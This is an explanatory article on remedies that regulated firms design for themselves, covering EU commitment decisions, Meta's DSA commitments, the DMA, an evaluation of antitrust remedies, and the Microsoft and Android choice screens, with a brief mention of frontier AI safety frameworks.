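# When Technology Firms Design Their Own Compliance: Competition Remedies, Privacy Consent and AI Safety Frameworks

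## When does a firm write the rules it will be held to?

A regulator that wants a company to change its conduct sometimes specifies what the company should do instead. Often it lets the company propose a measure, such as a screen that asks phone owners to pick a browser, a new fee schedule for app developers, or a dialog that asks people to agree to the use of their data. A self-designed remedy is a measure that a regulated firm proposes or builds itself and that the regulator then uses to judge the firm's compliance.

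In American competition law, the practice dates to 1906, when the Department of Justice adopted its first consent decree. It has since spread widely. According to the OECD's background note *Remedies and commitments in abuse cases* (2022), 86% of the 130 jurisdictions with antitrust laws let their authorities accept offers from firms under investigation. In OECD countries, about 41% of abuse-of-dominance cases between 2015 and 2020 involved a settlement or commitments. (A powerful firm abuses its dominance when it uses its position to shut out rivals or exploit customers.) Similar arrangements have developed in privacy law and in the EU's rules for online platforms. Developers of the most capable AI models write frontier safety frameworks, which state the dangerous capabilities the developers test for and what they will do when a model reaches them. Some laws now hold the developers to what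 they wrote.

### Five choices inside every remedy

A remedy involves several choices that different people can make, so asking who designed it is too coarse. Someone sets the goal, such as letting phone users choose freely among browsers. Someone picks the mechanism, such as a choice screen in place of a preset browser. Someone chooses the measure of success, which might be the share of users who see the screen or the share who pick a rival, and a remedy can succeed on one measure and fail on the other. Someone checks the result, and someone has the power to change the terms when phones or markets change.

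The table shows who makes each choice under five arrangements, two of which come from EU competition law. A prohibition decision (Article 7 of Regulation 1/2003) finds a breach, orders the firm to end it and may impose a remedy and a fine. A commitment decision (Article 9 of the same regulation) makes the firm's own offer legally binding and closes the case without finding a breach. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is the EU's law for the largest platforms, known as gatekeepers.

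| Arrangement | Goal | Mechanism | Measure of success | Who checks | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition decision | Commission | Commission, or the firm if the order is only to stop | Commission | Commission | Commission; courts on appeal |
| Commitment decision | Commission, through its stated concerns | Firm, after outside comment | Firm proposes, Commission accepts | Commission, sometimes with a monitoring trustee | Commission, on request or on its own initiative |
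| DMA | EU legislature | Gatekeeper, unless the Commission specifies it | Gatekeeper offers evidence, Commission judges it | Commission | Gatekeeper, within the legal duty |
| US consent order | Agency | Agency and firm, by negotiation | Agency and firm, by negotiation | Agency, sometimes with an outside monitor | Federal Trade Commission for its own orders; a court for Justice Department decrees |
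| Frontier safety framework | Developer, subject to any legal minimum | Developer | Developer | Mostly the developer | Developer |

A monitoring trustee is an outside person or firm, usually paid by the regulated company, that checks compliance and reports to the regulator.

Even under a prohibition (the first row), a firm can often design its own remedy. The European Union's *Remedies and Commitments in Abuse Cases* (2022), written for an OECD meeting, explains that the usual remedy is a plain cease-and-desist order. The firm must stop the conduct and avoid anything equivalent, but it decides how. From the adoption of Regulation 1/2003 to the time of the paper, the Commission went further in only five cases. One line of case law may even let the firm choose whenever several remedies would work, although the paper argues that this reading is too narrow.

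Most EU remedies, whether imposed or offered, are behavioural, meaning that they require the firm to do, or not do, certain things. Structural remedies, such as the sale of a business, are rarer. The European Union paper concedes that behavioural remedies often are harder to design well, are easier to circumvent and need longer supervision.

### How an offer becomes binding

The commitment procedure starts from an open investigation. The authority makes a preliminary assessment and tells the firm its concerns. The firm may then offer commitments, but the authority cannot demand them. In the EU no formal deadline applies, so a firm can wait until after the Commission has sent its Statement of Objections, the formal list of charges. The Commission can refuse the offer. It does not use the procedure where it intends to impose a fine, and generally considers cartels too serious for it.

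If the offer looks promising, the Commission runs a market test, a consultation in which rivals, customers and others comment on the proposed remedy. It publishes a summary of the case and the full text of the commitments, and gives them at least a month to respond. The firm often improves its offer in response to their comments. Talks can also fail at this stage. Google and the Commission spent years revising commitments on how Google displayed its own shopping results, but the case still ended in a prohibition decision.

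Once the Commission is satisfied with a firm's commitments, it adopts a decision that makes them binding, usually for five years and occasionally for seven or ten, and declares that it has no further grounds for action. If the firm breaks a commitment, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its total annual turnover without proving the original abuse. *Commitment Decisions in EU Competition Enforcement* (Stones, 2019) cites a €561 million fine imposed on Microsoft under this power. The Commission can also reopen a case if the firm breaks a commitment or the facts change materially.

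### Meta's commitments of November 2026

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on how platforms handle illegal content and other risks, has the same mechanism. Its Article 71 closely follows the wording of the competition rule and includes the same grounds for reopening a case, but the DSA sets its own ceiling for fines, 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

On 30 November 2026 the Commission applied it to Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in a case that had begun on 30 April 2024. In preliminary findings of October 2025, the Commission objected that the process for reporting illegal content was so long and demanding that many users gave up, and that people who appealed against a moderation decision, such as the removal of a post, could neither explain their appeal nor attach evidence. Meta offered commitments in response, and the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's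 commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* gives the company four months to carry them out.

The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that Facebook and Instagram users will reach the reporting tool within two clicks, down from between 11 and 20. Meta will fill in the content's web address and, for signed-in users, their name. Users will choose from common categories such as fraud or illegal goods and will no longer have to supply a legal explanation. Meta will separate reports of illegal content from complaints about its own rules, and it will drop "emotionally manipulative language", including prompts to consult a lawyer before reporting. People who appeal will get a text box and can attach up to three files.

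The Commission had accepted DSA commitments before, but never from Meta. The European Commission's *Commission makes AliExpress' commitments under the Digital Services Act binding* (2025) describes one earlier set, from the shopping platform AliExpress. Other parts of the Meta investigation remain open, including deceptive advertising and the visibility of political content. A spokesperson said in The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) that platforms had not offered anything in those areas strong enough to make binding.

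Nearly every item in Meta's offer is an on-screen feature, and an official with a Facebook account could verify most of them in an afternoon. Those checks would cover implementation, which is whether the firm did what the remedy says, such as whether the tool is two clicks away, the text box exists and the files upload. Implementation is easily confused with effectiveness, which is whether the remedy achieved its purpose. Here, people who find illegal content should manage to report it, and people who have wrongly lost a post or an account should be able to get it back. To judge that, the Commission would need figures such as the share of users who finish a report after starting one, or the share of mistaken suspensions that Meta reverses, and how fast.

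Meta could implement every accepted change and appeals could still be ineffective. If software rejected appeals without anyone opening the attached files, the text box would not help a wrongly suspended user. Ströbele Romero (2026) raises this worry in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* ("Meta makes superficial improvements"), published by the German outlet netzpolitik.org. Martha Dimitratou, whose organisation Repro Uncensored documented more than 700 reports across Europe in 2026, wants Meta to explain who will review the evidence and how much of the review it will automate. She also wants the Commission to press for deadlines for lifting unjustified suspensions. The accepted changes, as reported, include no such deadlines. The Commission told the outlet that closing the case does not mean it has found that Meta complies with all the rules on reporting.

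Regulators and critics call measures "cosmetic compliance" when they meet the wording of a duty but leave the conduct or outcome it targets largely unchanged. It is too early to say whether the term fits Meta's changes, because the company has until the end of March 2027 to make them.

### The DMA: a duty without an agreed design

Under the DMA, the legislature wrote a list of duties, the Commission designates the gatekeepers, and each gatekeeper then has six months to comply, with no accusation to settle or offer to accept. For most, the deadline fell in early March 2024. *The Anatomy of the DMA Process*, by Feasey, Monti and de Streel, counted seven gatekeepers with 23 services between them when it was written.

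The gatekeeper designs its own compliance measures. Apple, for instance, must let app developers tell customers about offers outside its App Store, and Apple works out what links and screens this involves. A gatekeeper must ensure compliance and demonstrate that its measures work, whereas in a competition case the Commission has to build the case against the firm. The gatekeeper also appoints a compliance officer and publishes a report on its measures, which it updates at least once a year.

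The Commission does not, however, approve the design in advance. Feasey and colleagues interviewed 21 organisations between September 2024 and February 2025, including three gatekeepers and 14 businesses that depend on gatekeepers' services. The sample is small, but many of the answers agreed. Gatekeepers and the Commission had begun holding extensive informal talks, although the DMA does not provide for them. Gatekeepers complained that officials would not say whether a planned measure was good enough. Feasey and colleagues offer several explanations. The Commission regards some duties as clear enough already. Its staff are used to competition cases, where an authority tends to reject proposals until an acceptable one arrives. They may also lack a settled way of weighing competing considerations, or fear that a firm will exploit early guidance in later litigation, since the Commission would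 have given it while knowing less than the firm did.

In their view, this may give gatekeepers an incentive to comply in stages, making some changes by the deadline and then waiting for a reaction before making more. Some of this is unavoidable with complex products, but it delays compliance, and repeated redesigns of a choice screen could tire the users it is meant to help. Some smaller businesses had a different complaint. They described their dealings with the Commission as a "black box", in which they handed over information and never learned what became of it. A market test would at least have given them the full text of a proposal and a date for comments.

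The Commission can issue a specification decision that spells out what a gatekeeper must do, as it did twice in March 2025 for Apple's duties to make its devices work with other companies' products. It can also find non-compliance and impose a fine, and it adopted its first such decisions, against Apple and Meta, in April 2025. A gatekeeper may itself ask for a specification, but none had done so when Feasey and colleagues wrote, despite complaints about missing guidance. This may be because gatekeepers value the freedom to design their own compliance more than they value certainty.

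### Why regulators accept the firm's design

Regulators most often cite speed as the reason for letting firms write their own commitments. The European Union paper argues that commitments can take effect sooner than a contested decision, which matters in digital markets because rivals may be gone before a long case ends. It adds that firms can carry out their own design faster and may offer more than the Commission could have imposed.

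The evidence that commitment decisions are faster is weak. The OECD note cites two studies from 2014 which found that EU commitment decisions took on average 15% longer than infringement decisions. Stones reports calculations that put technology cases among the slowest. Meta's DSA commitments took 31 months from the opening of proceedings, 13 of them after the preliminary findings. The Commission itself seems to see a problem. According to the International Center for Law & Economics's comments on a consultation about reforming Regulation 1/2003, the Commission asked whether to set deadlines for offers to speed up these decisions.

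A stronger argument for letting firms design their own compliance is that they know more. A platform understands its code, its users and the side effects of a change far better than officials do, and Feasey and colleagues describe this gap as particularly acute in digital sectors. But the same knowledge lets a firm see which of several designs that look acceptable will change least. The Commission can narrow the gap by comparing how different gatekeepers meet the same duty. One gatekeeper told the researchers it had been through such a comparison, but most of the business users had seen no sign of one.

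Commitments also reduce litigation, because a firm seldom sues over terms it drafted, and the authority can spend the staff time this saves elsewhere. The record is mixed on how often the resulting measures work.

### No breach, little precedent, few judges

A commitment decision contains no finding of breach. The firm avoids a fine, and if it repeats the conduct, the authority cannot treat it as a repeat offender. Customers or rivals who want damages have to prove the infringement themselves.

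Other firms also learn less from a commitment decision. A prohibition decision usually comes with fuller reasoning, which a court may then confirm or correct. After a commitment decision, a company in a similar position knows what one firm agreed to do, but not whether the law required it. Stones gives the example of Rambus, a chip designer that the Commission suspected of hiding its patents while an industry standard was under discussion. The Commission secured commitments over conduct that, in Stones's view, bore no relation to existing EU competition law. The procedure can therefore let a regulator obtain concessions it might never have won in court, as well as let a firm off lightly. The OECD note adds that authorities may be most tempted to settle in novel cases, where they run the greatest risk of losing and where others would learn the most from a ruling. Economists have also modelled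 how the prospect of settlement affects a firm's incentive to obey the law.

Courts could supply some of the missing discipline, but a judgment on diamond sales limits how far they will go. Alrosa, the world's second-largest producer of rough diamonds, had agreed to sell $800 million worth a year to the largest, De Beers, for five years. When the Commission objected, the two companies jointly offered to cut the sales in stages to $275 million, but the Commission did not accept. In January 2006 De Beers alone offered to stop all purchases from Alrosa from 2009, and the Commission made that offer binding within a month. Alrosa, which stood to lose a very large customer because of a promise it had not made, challenged the decision in court. The EU's General Court annulled the decision in 2007 as disproportionate, but the higher court reversed that ruling (Court of Justice of the European Union,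 *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court*, 2010).

*European Commission v Alrosa Company Ltd* (2010) applies a looser test to remedies a firm offers than to those the Commission imposes, because the firm has consented to them. Any remedy the Commission imposes after finding a breach must be the least burdensome one that works. When it accepts an offer, it need only check that the commitments address its concerns and that the firm has not offered a less burdensome package that would also do so. It does not have to look for better solutions itself, and courts may overturn its assessment only if it is manifestly wrong. The Court reasoned that the firm knowingly accepts terms that may go further than the Commission could have ordered, and in return avoids a finding of infringement and a possible fine.

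Because the Commission should accept the lightest adequate package a firm offers, the firm has reason to start with a minimal offer and improve it in steps. Stones calls this "salami tactics", a phrase from the legal scholar Florian Wagner-von Papp.

Alrosa complained that the commitments went too far. Courts have been just as reluctant to overturn commitments when a rival argues that they are too weak, which is the more likely problem when the firm drafts them. Morningstar, a supplier of financial data, challenged commitments meant to help customers switch away from its competitor Reuters, and the General Court upheld them in 2016. According to Stones, it made no difference to the judges that stronger terms were possible, or that no customer had switched since the decision. The court was deciding whether the commitments answered the Commission's original concerns, and poor results afterwards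 did not settle that question.

Cengiz (2011) argues that such a deferential standard offers too little protection against misuse of the Commission's power. Stones agrees that the Court missed an opportunity but thinks critics have focused on the wrong problem, because a stricter test would change little when so few cases reach the courts. Leaving aside one challenge that the claimant withdrew, Stones counts only four sets of commitments that had reached the EU courts in fifteen years. In two of the resulting disputes, the judges mainly discussed the remedy and barely addressed whether the original conduct was illegal. Stones proposes that the courts automatically review every commitment decision. That would produce the missing precedents but lose some of the savings in time and litigation that the procedure is supposed to provide.

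## How often have remedies offered by firms worked in EU competition cases?

Courts rarely examine commitments, so most of the evidence on whether they work comes from researchers who review old cases. The fullest such review for EU competition law is *Ex post evaluation of the implementation and effectiveness of EU antitrust remedies*, which the Commission ordered and then published on 20 February 2025. The law firm Grimaldi Alliance and the economic consultancy NERA led the study, and their team included Thomas Hoehn, a monitoring trustee.

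The evaluators catalogued 108 non-cartel Commission decisions from 2003 to 2022, of which 57 were prohibitions and 51 were commitment decisions. They then studied twelve cases in depth. Firms had fully carried out about three quarters of the remedies in those cases, but fewer than half of the remedies had fully achieved their purpose.

### From 108 decisions to twelve cases

About 80% of the prohibitions only required the firm to stop the conduct, which left no separate remedy to evaluate. Twelve also imposed a remedy, although the EU's 2022 paper for the OECD counted only five, presumably because it defined a remedy more narrowly. Of the twelve, the evaluators excluded four that the courts were still reviewing and one that a court had annulled at least in part. They selected the five most important of the remaining seven.

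The evaluators set aside two commitment decisions for similar reasons and ranked the other 49. They scored a case higher if its decision was long, if the decision was often downloaded or cited, and if the decision and press release discussed the remedy at length. They then picked seven from the top of the ranking, making sure the sample covered different years, industries and kinds of remedy.

For *Study on the effectiveness of EU antitrust remedies* (Arenas, 2025), the team conducted 60 oral or written interviews with Commission case teams, the firms concerned, monitoring trustees, and market participants such as customers and competitors. It also interviewed 17 scholars, practitioners and officials about remedies in general. The study's grades are informed judgments. The team did not attempt a rigorous quantitative analysis, which would have limited it to far fewer cases.

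The evaluators gave each remedy one grade for implementation and another for effectiveness, measuring effectiveness against the objective in the Commission's own decision. Several of them explain in Wolters Kluwer's *How Effective Have EU Antitrust Remedies Been under Regulation 1/2003?* that if a decision aimed only to end some conduct, a firm that ended it also earned full marks for effectiveness. If the decision aimed higher, a badly designed remedy could fall short even when the firm did everything the remedy required. The effectiveness grades therefore partly reflect how much the Commission was trying to achieve.

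The table gives the results Arenas presented. Microsoft appears twice because its case involved two separate remedies. "Mixed" means a behavioural remedy with structural elements.

| Case | Year | Origin | Remedy | Type | Implementation | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (media player) | 2004 | Imposed | Offer Windows without the player | Behavioural | Full | None |
| Microsoft (technical information) | 2004 | Imposed | Give rivals access to information | Behavioural | Partial | Partial |
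| Mastercard | 2007 | Imposed | Cap fees between banks | Behavioural | None | None |
| Motorola | 2014 | Imposed | Remove contract clauses | Behavioural | Full | Full |
| ARA (waste recycling) | 2016 | Imposed | Sell assets | Structural | Full | Full |
| AB InBev (beer) | 2019 | Imposed | Use labels in several languages | Behavioural | Full | Full |
| Rambus | 2009 | Offered | Cap patent royalties | Behavioural | Full | Partial |
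| British Airways, American Airlines, Iberia | 2010 | Offered | Release airport slots | Mixed | Partial | Partial |
| ENI (gas) | 2010 | Offered | Sell assets | Structural | Full | Partial |
| E-books | 2012 | Offered | Change contracts | Behavioural | Full | Partial |
| Deutsche Bahn | 2013 | Offered | Open infrastructure, separate operations | Mixed | Full | Full |
| Broadcom | 2020 | Offered | Remove contract clauses | Behavioural | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
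| Aspen (medicines) | 2021 | Offered | Cap prices | Behavioural | Full | Full |

Leaving out Broadcom, the count is as follows.

| Origin | Remedies | Fully implemented | Fully effective | Partly effective | Ineffective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Offered | 6 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Firms complied slightly better with the remedies they had offered than with those the Commission imposed. But four of the six offered remedies fell short of their purpose, and in three of those cases (Rambus, ENI and E-books) the firms had done everything they promised. Microsoft's media player remedy was the only imposed one that was fully implemented but had disappointing results. This is roughly what one would expect if firms promise what they know they can deliver and the Commission accepts promises that turn out to be too small.

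However, two imposed remedies failed completely, while no offered ones did. Which group did better depends on how partial successes are counted. If each counts as half a success, the offered remedies score four out of six and the imposed ones three and a half.

### Why Deutsche Bahn's remedy worked and Rambus's only partly did

Deutsche Bahn, the German rail company, ran trains and also supplied electricity to competing train operators. The Commission was concerned about a margin squeeze, in which a firm charges rivals so much for something they need that they cannot compete with its own services. Under the 2013 commitments, Deutsche Bahn opened its power network to other electricity suppliers and separated some of its operations.

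The remedy probably worked because rivals could buy electricity from someone else and no longer had to rely on Deutsche Bahn to set a fair price. It also depended on train operators to act, and their large power bills gave them a strong reason to compare suppliers.

The European Commission's *Commission accepts commitments from Rambus lowering memory chip royalty rates* (2009) describes Rambus's offer to cap its royalties for certain patents on DRAM, the chips that hold data temporarily in a computer. Rambus also published standard five-year licences for anyone who wanted one, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Electronic Communications & IT*.

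The terms of the deal suggest why it only partly worked. If Rambus did hide its patents from the rest of the industry, as the Commission suspected, the harm began when chipmakers committed to technology they might otherwise have avoided. A cap on later royalties lowers the cost of that choice but does not let them choose again. The evaluators consider that a remedy should, where possible, remove the effects of the conduct as well as stop it, and a price cap can remove only some of those effects.

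The Commission may also have been negotiating from a weak position. According to Crowell & Moring, the US Federal Trade Commission found in 2006 that Rambus had unlawfully monopolised the market, but an appeals court set that decision aside in 2008. That defeat would have given the Commission good reason to settle for a modest offer.

An imposed remedy can also fail because it is poorly designed, as happened with Microsoft's media player. The Commission ordered Microsoft to offer a version of Windows without the player but did not require a lower price. Microsoft charged the same for both versions, so buyers had little reason to choose the one that did less. The remedy counts as imposed, although Microsoft decided the most important part, the price.

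The Commission appears to have learned from this. In 2025 it accepted commitments from Microsoft over Teams, a workplace chat and video-calling program that Microsoft had bundled with Office. According to the European Commission's *Report on Competition Policy 2025* (2026), Microsoft must sell Office without Teams at a reduced price, let customers with long-term licences switch to that version, and make sure competing programs work with its own.

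### How much weight the comparison can bear

Offered and imposed remedies differ by one case on each measure. If the evaluators had graded one more commitment as fully effective, the two groups would have tied at three out of six.

A remedy's date predicts its grade much better than whether it was offered or imposed. None of the seven remedies from 2012 or earlier was fully effective, while all five later ones with a clear result were. Offered remedies look worse on full effectiveness only because the sample contains four old offered remedies and three old imposed ones.

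The evaluators think the trend shows that the Commission has become better at remedies. That may be right, but the selection of cases also makes the later years look better. The evaluators excluded four prohibitions because of pending court cases, and three of these were Google decisions adopted between 2017 and 2019. Those three would have been a much harder test than a remedy requiring new labels on beer, because they involved a dominant platform with strong reasons to resist.

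Without the Google cases, the sample has no case that centred on the design of a platform's interface, such as the order of search results or the wording of a screen. It also leaves out Microsoft's 2009 commitments on browsers. The evaluation shows how firms have carried out price caps, contract changes and asset sales, but it offers little direct evidence on choice screens or consent dialogs.

The cases with offered remedies also differed from those with imposed remedies at the outset. Firms decide whether to offer a remedy, and they are more likely to do so when it would burden them little, while cases in which the Commission wants a fine end up in the imposed group. Offered remedies may therefore have been used on easier problems, which makes their modest results less impressive. The two groups are not fully distinct either, since ARA's remedy counts as imposed but came through a procedure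 in which the firm cooperates with the Commission.

Some grades are also provisional. The Aspen commitment, one of only two rated fully effective, was still in force when the evaluators graded it. Even in finished cases, it can be hard to tell whether a market stayed the same because the remedy failed or because the original conduct had done little harm. Because the evaluators chose prominent cases, their results may not hold for the many commitments that attracted less attention.

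To guard against conflicts of interest within the team, NERA and Hoehn took no part in evaluating the Microsoft case, which they had worked on, and Hoehn also stayed out of the Mastercard evaluation.

### Behavioural and structural remedies

The evaluators concluded that purely behavioural remedies worked less well than those with some structural element. Of the eight purely behavioural remedies with a clear result, three were fully effective, three partly effective and two ineffective. Of the four structural or mixed remedies, two were fully effective and two partly effective. These results support that conclusion, but the difference is small.

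A common explanation is that behavioural remedies are hard to police. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Fixing the Fix* (2025) warns that without strong oversight, firms may exploit loopholes, delay, or follow the letter of a remedy while ignoring its spirit. Firms fully implemented six of the eight behavioural remedies and three of the four others, the same proportion, so delay and outright disobedience do not explain the pattern here. Following the letter but not the spirit fits better, and a monitor who only checks whether the firm has kept its promises would not catch it.

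Selling assets does not guarantee success either. ENI made the sales it had promised, but the remedy was only partly effective. All six purely structural commitments in the wider set of 108 decisions concerned energy markets, where a pipeline or a power plant can be sold as a unit. The equivalent for a browser or an app store is less obvious. The evaluators nonetheless want the Commission to consider structural remedies more often and sometimes to prefer them, according to *20 years of antitrust remedies in review*, a summary by another law firm, Paul Weiss.

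### What the evaluators recommended

Most of the criticism concerns prohibition decisions. The Commission must run a market test before it accepts commitments but not before it imposes a remedy, and the evaluators want it to test imposed remedies too wherever possible. In complex cases, they suggest that it first decide whether the firm broke the law and then design the remedy in a separate decision. They would also delete the rule that lets the Commission impose a structural remedy only if no equally effective behavioural remedy exists or if the behavioural remedy would burden the firm more.

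The evaluators want monitoring trustees to become the default for both imposed and offered remedies. The Commission has appointed none in a prohibition case since Microsoft, in which the General Court ruled that it could not delegate its investigative powers to a trustee and make the firm pay. In commitment cases, trustees oversaw about half of the purely behavioural remedies, most of the mixed ones and all of the structural ones. This difference is another reason to be cautious about the comparison, since firms may have carried out their own offers more faithfully because they were being monitored rather than because they had written the terms.

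The evaluators recommend that the Commission be able to ask a firm to propose several trustee candidates, have the final say on which one is appointed, and replace a trustee quickly if a conflict of interest arises. One evaluator works as a trustee, so readers may want to discount this advice slightly, though the case for outside checks does not depend on it.

Other proposals aim to help the Commission learn from experience. It would evaluate more past remedies, publish guidance and model texts as it already does for mergers, and set up a specialist remedies unit. Independent technical advisers could help with difficult designs before a decision. The evaluators also encourage wider use of commitments in suitable cases. The implementation grades support this recommendation better than the effectiveness grades do.

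### What the Commission has done since

Kar, Dewald and Noelanders (2025), in *Key Findings From EU Report On Antitrust Remedies*, point out that the findings do not bind the Commission. So far it has taken up only part of the advice. The European Commission's *Call for Evidence for an Impact Assessment* (2025) lists options for revising Regulation 1/2003, including the possible deadline for commitment offers and easier use of interim measures, which are temporary orders that protect competition while an investigation continues. None of the options covers trustees, market tests for imposed remedies or the ranking of structural remedies.

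The consumer organisation BEUC, which responded to the consultation, asks the European Commission in *Effective enforcement of antitrust proceedings* (2025) to clarify which types of remedy are available. The Commission's *Revision of Regulation 1/2003* (2025), a presentation to national governments that November, lists remedies among the topics that respondents raised outside the consultation's scope.

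Interim measures have advanced furthest. Many respondents supported changing the legal test, although Noerr's *Reform of Regulation 1/2003* (2026) reports strong criticism of the idea of letting the Commission act without first hearing the firm. The evaluators had found only one case, against Broadcom, in which the Commission imposed interim measures under the regulation. In June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp for rival AI assistants while it investigated, as EUbusiness' *Meta must restore access to WhatsApp to AI rivals, says EU* (2026) reports.

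The wider revision will take longer. Under the Commission's timetable, it would propose the revision in the third quarter of 2026, and the Council, which represents the member states, would adopt it in 2027 or 2028. Until then, the Commission cannot make a firm pay for a trustee in a prohibition case.

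## What do choice screens show about leaving design to the firm?

Choice screens ask users to pick a browser or search engine. The EU has relied on them three times, and the firms built them differently each time. Microsoft offered a screen for Windows as a commitment in 2009. Google introduced one for Android phones in 2020, after a prohibition decision. Since March 2024 the DMA has required gatekeepers to show browser choice screens on iPhones and Android phones. Economists have measured the effects of all three, which helps fill the gap left by the Commission's evaluation.

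Choice screens are based on the observation that people tend to keep whatever came with their device, which is why firms pay heavily to be the default. *Choice Screen Auctions* (Ostrovsky, 2020) cites analysts' estimates that Google pays Apple around $10 billion a year to be the default search engine in Apple's browser, Safari. A product that leads mainly because of inertia should lose many users when people are asked to choose, but even a perfectly designed screen will change little if most people prefer that product anyway.

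### Microsoft: 84 million downloads and fourteen missing months

Ostrovsky recounts that Microsoft proposed a browser choice screen as early as 1999, in talks with the US Department of Justice, but it was not adopted then. Ten years later the European Commission was investigating whether Microsoft distorted competition by tying its browser, Internet Explorer, to Windows. Microsoft offered a choice screen to close the case, and in December 2009 the Commission made the offer binding for five years.

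From March 2010, European Windows users who had Internet Explorer as their default saw a list of the 12 most popular browsers in the region. They could install as many as they liked or keep what they had, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. By November, users had downloaded 84 million browsers through the screen, which the European Commission's press release *Antitrust* (2013) presents as a great success.

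Download counts tend to overstate the screen's effect, however, because one person can download several browsers and keep using the old one, and many people were leaving Internet Explorer anyway. Vasquez Duque (2025), in *The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)*, compared Europe with other high-income countries and estimated that the screen lowered Internet Explorer's market share by about two percentage points (uncertainty range 0.6 to 3.6). Internet Explorer was losing share worldwide, so most of its decline in Europe would have happened without the screen.

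Microsoft later failed to deliver the screen to some computers. It distributed the screen through Windows Update, which uses "detection logic" to determine which software each computer should get. Microsoft (2012) said its engineers had not realised they needed to update this logic when the company released Service Pack 1, a new version of Windows 7. Computers that came with the new version never received the screen. The Commission found that the failure lasted from May 2011 to July 2012 and affected 15 million users in the EU. Microsoft first estimated that 28 million computers were affected, although it calculated that the screen had still reached about 90% of the computers that should have had it.

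Joaquín Almunia, then the EU's competition commissioner, explained that the Commission had let Microsoft monitor its own compliance because the commitment seemed so straightforward, as Pinsent Masons' *Regulator will be 'stricter' in monitoring commitments made to resolve competition concerns* reports. In December 2011, about seven months into the gap, Microsoft told the Commission that it was complying. The Commission had not appointed a monitoring trustee, which Almunia later called "naive", according to Jones Day's *Antitrust Alert*.

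Two of Microsoft's competitors, Google and the browser maker Opera, reported the failure to the Commission, according to a Financial Times story cited in eWeek's *Google Turned In Microsoft in EU Browser Penalty Case*. Both companies declined to comment to Computerworld. After the Commission passed on the reports, Microsoft found the fault, wrote a fix within one business day and began distributing it the next day.

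An official could have caught the problem by buying a new computer and switching it on. The Commission fined Microsoft €561 million, about 1% of the company's annual turnover. This was the first time it had fined a company for breaking a commitment decision. The Commission took Microsoft's cooperation into account but did not accept that a technical error excused the breach.

Rivals are useful monitors because they lose money when a remedy fails. But they can notice a missing choice screen more easily than a weak one, and if they complain about a weak one, the firm can answer that it has done what it promised.

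### Android: an auction that favoured unpopular search engines

In July 2018 the Commission fined Google €4.34 billion, partly for making phone manufacturers install its search app and its Chrome browser if they wanted the Play Store, Android's main app store. Google had 90 days to stop or face further penalties, according to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2018). (The fine, by then €4.125 billion, became final in July 2026 when Google lost its last appeal, as Gupta, in *Google fined €4.34B over Android licensing restrictions*, records.)

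Google developed the choice screen in consultation with the Commission, which did not formally impose one. In *Changes to the Android Choice Screen in Europe*, Google described it as going further than the ruling required. From March 2020, people setting up a new Android device in Europe picked one of four search engines. Google always had one place and auctioned the other three separately in each country. The three highest bidders won, and each paid Google the fourth-highest bid whenever a user selected it.

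Google called the auction a fair and objective way to fill the screen, and said it let search engines decide how much appearing there was worth to them. But Google charged them for being picked rather than for appearing, and Ostrovsky shows that this can change who wins. A simplified auction with one place and two bidders illustrates this.

| | Engine A | Engine B |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per installation | €10 | €4 |
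| Share of users who pick it when they see it | 1% | 5% |
| Most it can bid per installation | €10 | €4 |
| Most it can bid per appearance | €0.10 | €0.20 |

If Google charges per installation, A wins because it can bid up to €10 and B only €4. If Google charges per appearance, popularity counts too. Each appearance brings A an average of €0.10 (1% of €10) and B an average of €0.20 (5% of €4), so B wins.

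Of every 100 users, 99 stay with Google when A is on the screen and 95 when B is. The winner pays the losing bid, so for every 100 screens Google collects €4 from A (one installation at €4) or €10 from B (100 appearances at €0.10). Charging per installation therefore earns Google €6 less in fees but keeps four more users. Google gains overall if each user is worth more than €1.50 to it.

Competition makes the distortion worse when Google charges per installation. In Ostrovsky's model, search engines can earn more from each user by showing more intrusive advertising, but this makes them less popular. Each additional bidder strengthens the incentive to advertise this way. Ostrovsky calls the extreme case a "race to the bottom". When Google charges per appearance instead, additional bidders make the expected winner more popular.

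The results of the first three rounds, held in 31 countries in 2020, fit the theory. One search engine won a place in every country in every round, although its app had fewer than 50,000 installations worldwide. Microsoft's Bing and the privacy-focused DuckDuckGo each had more than 10 million. These results do not prove that Google chose the format to keep users, but a regulator would not have needed to prove that, because the incentive was visible in the published rules.

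Rivals also objected to other parts of the design. Bidders had to compete for only four places on the screen, an artificially low number. Users could not return to the screen without a factory reset, and DuckDuckGo counted more than 15 presses to change the search engine by hand, according to Search Engine Land's *Google drops the auction from its search choice screen*. In October 2020 five search engines, including DuckDuckGo and the German company Ecosia, complained in an open letter to Google and the Commission.

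Google announced in June 2021 that it would drop the auction. Engadget's *Google will let rivals appear as default search engine options on Android* reports that the Commission had raised the matter after hearing from competitors. The law firm Hausfeld thinks Google wanted to avoid non-compliance proceedings. From September, search engines could appear for free. The screen showed up to 12, with each country's five most popular at the top in random order. By then, more than three years after the original decision, Google's share of mobile searches in Europe was stable at 97%, according to Bloomberg's *Google Bows to EU, Rivals With Android Choice-Screen Tweaks*.

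### What the Android screen achieved, and why Russia and Turkey differ

Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2025), in *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, estimated the effect by comparing Google's share of mobile searches before and after the change, in countries with and without an intervention. Google lost less than one percentage point in the European Economic Area (the EU and three neighbouring countries) and more than ten after interventions in Russia and Turkey.

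The auction explains only a little of that gap. The working-paper version, also called *Competition and Defaults in Online Search* (2023), found similar patterns for the auction and for the free screen that replaced it. It also found that established competitors such as Bing and DuckDuckGo gained, not just the obscure engines that did well in the auctions.

The working paper suggests that Google's choice of audience mattered more. Google showed the screen only on new devices, so most people who already had an Android phone never saw it. The researchers estimate that Google's share would have fallen by about three points if all Android users had seen the screen, and by about the same amount if the strongest local rival had always had a place on it. These figures are rough and come from a version of the paper that put the screen's actual effect at up to two points, which is higher than the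 final estimate. Even so, they suggest that a better design could have had several times the effect and that Google would still have kept well over 90% of the market.

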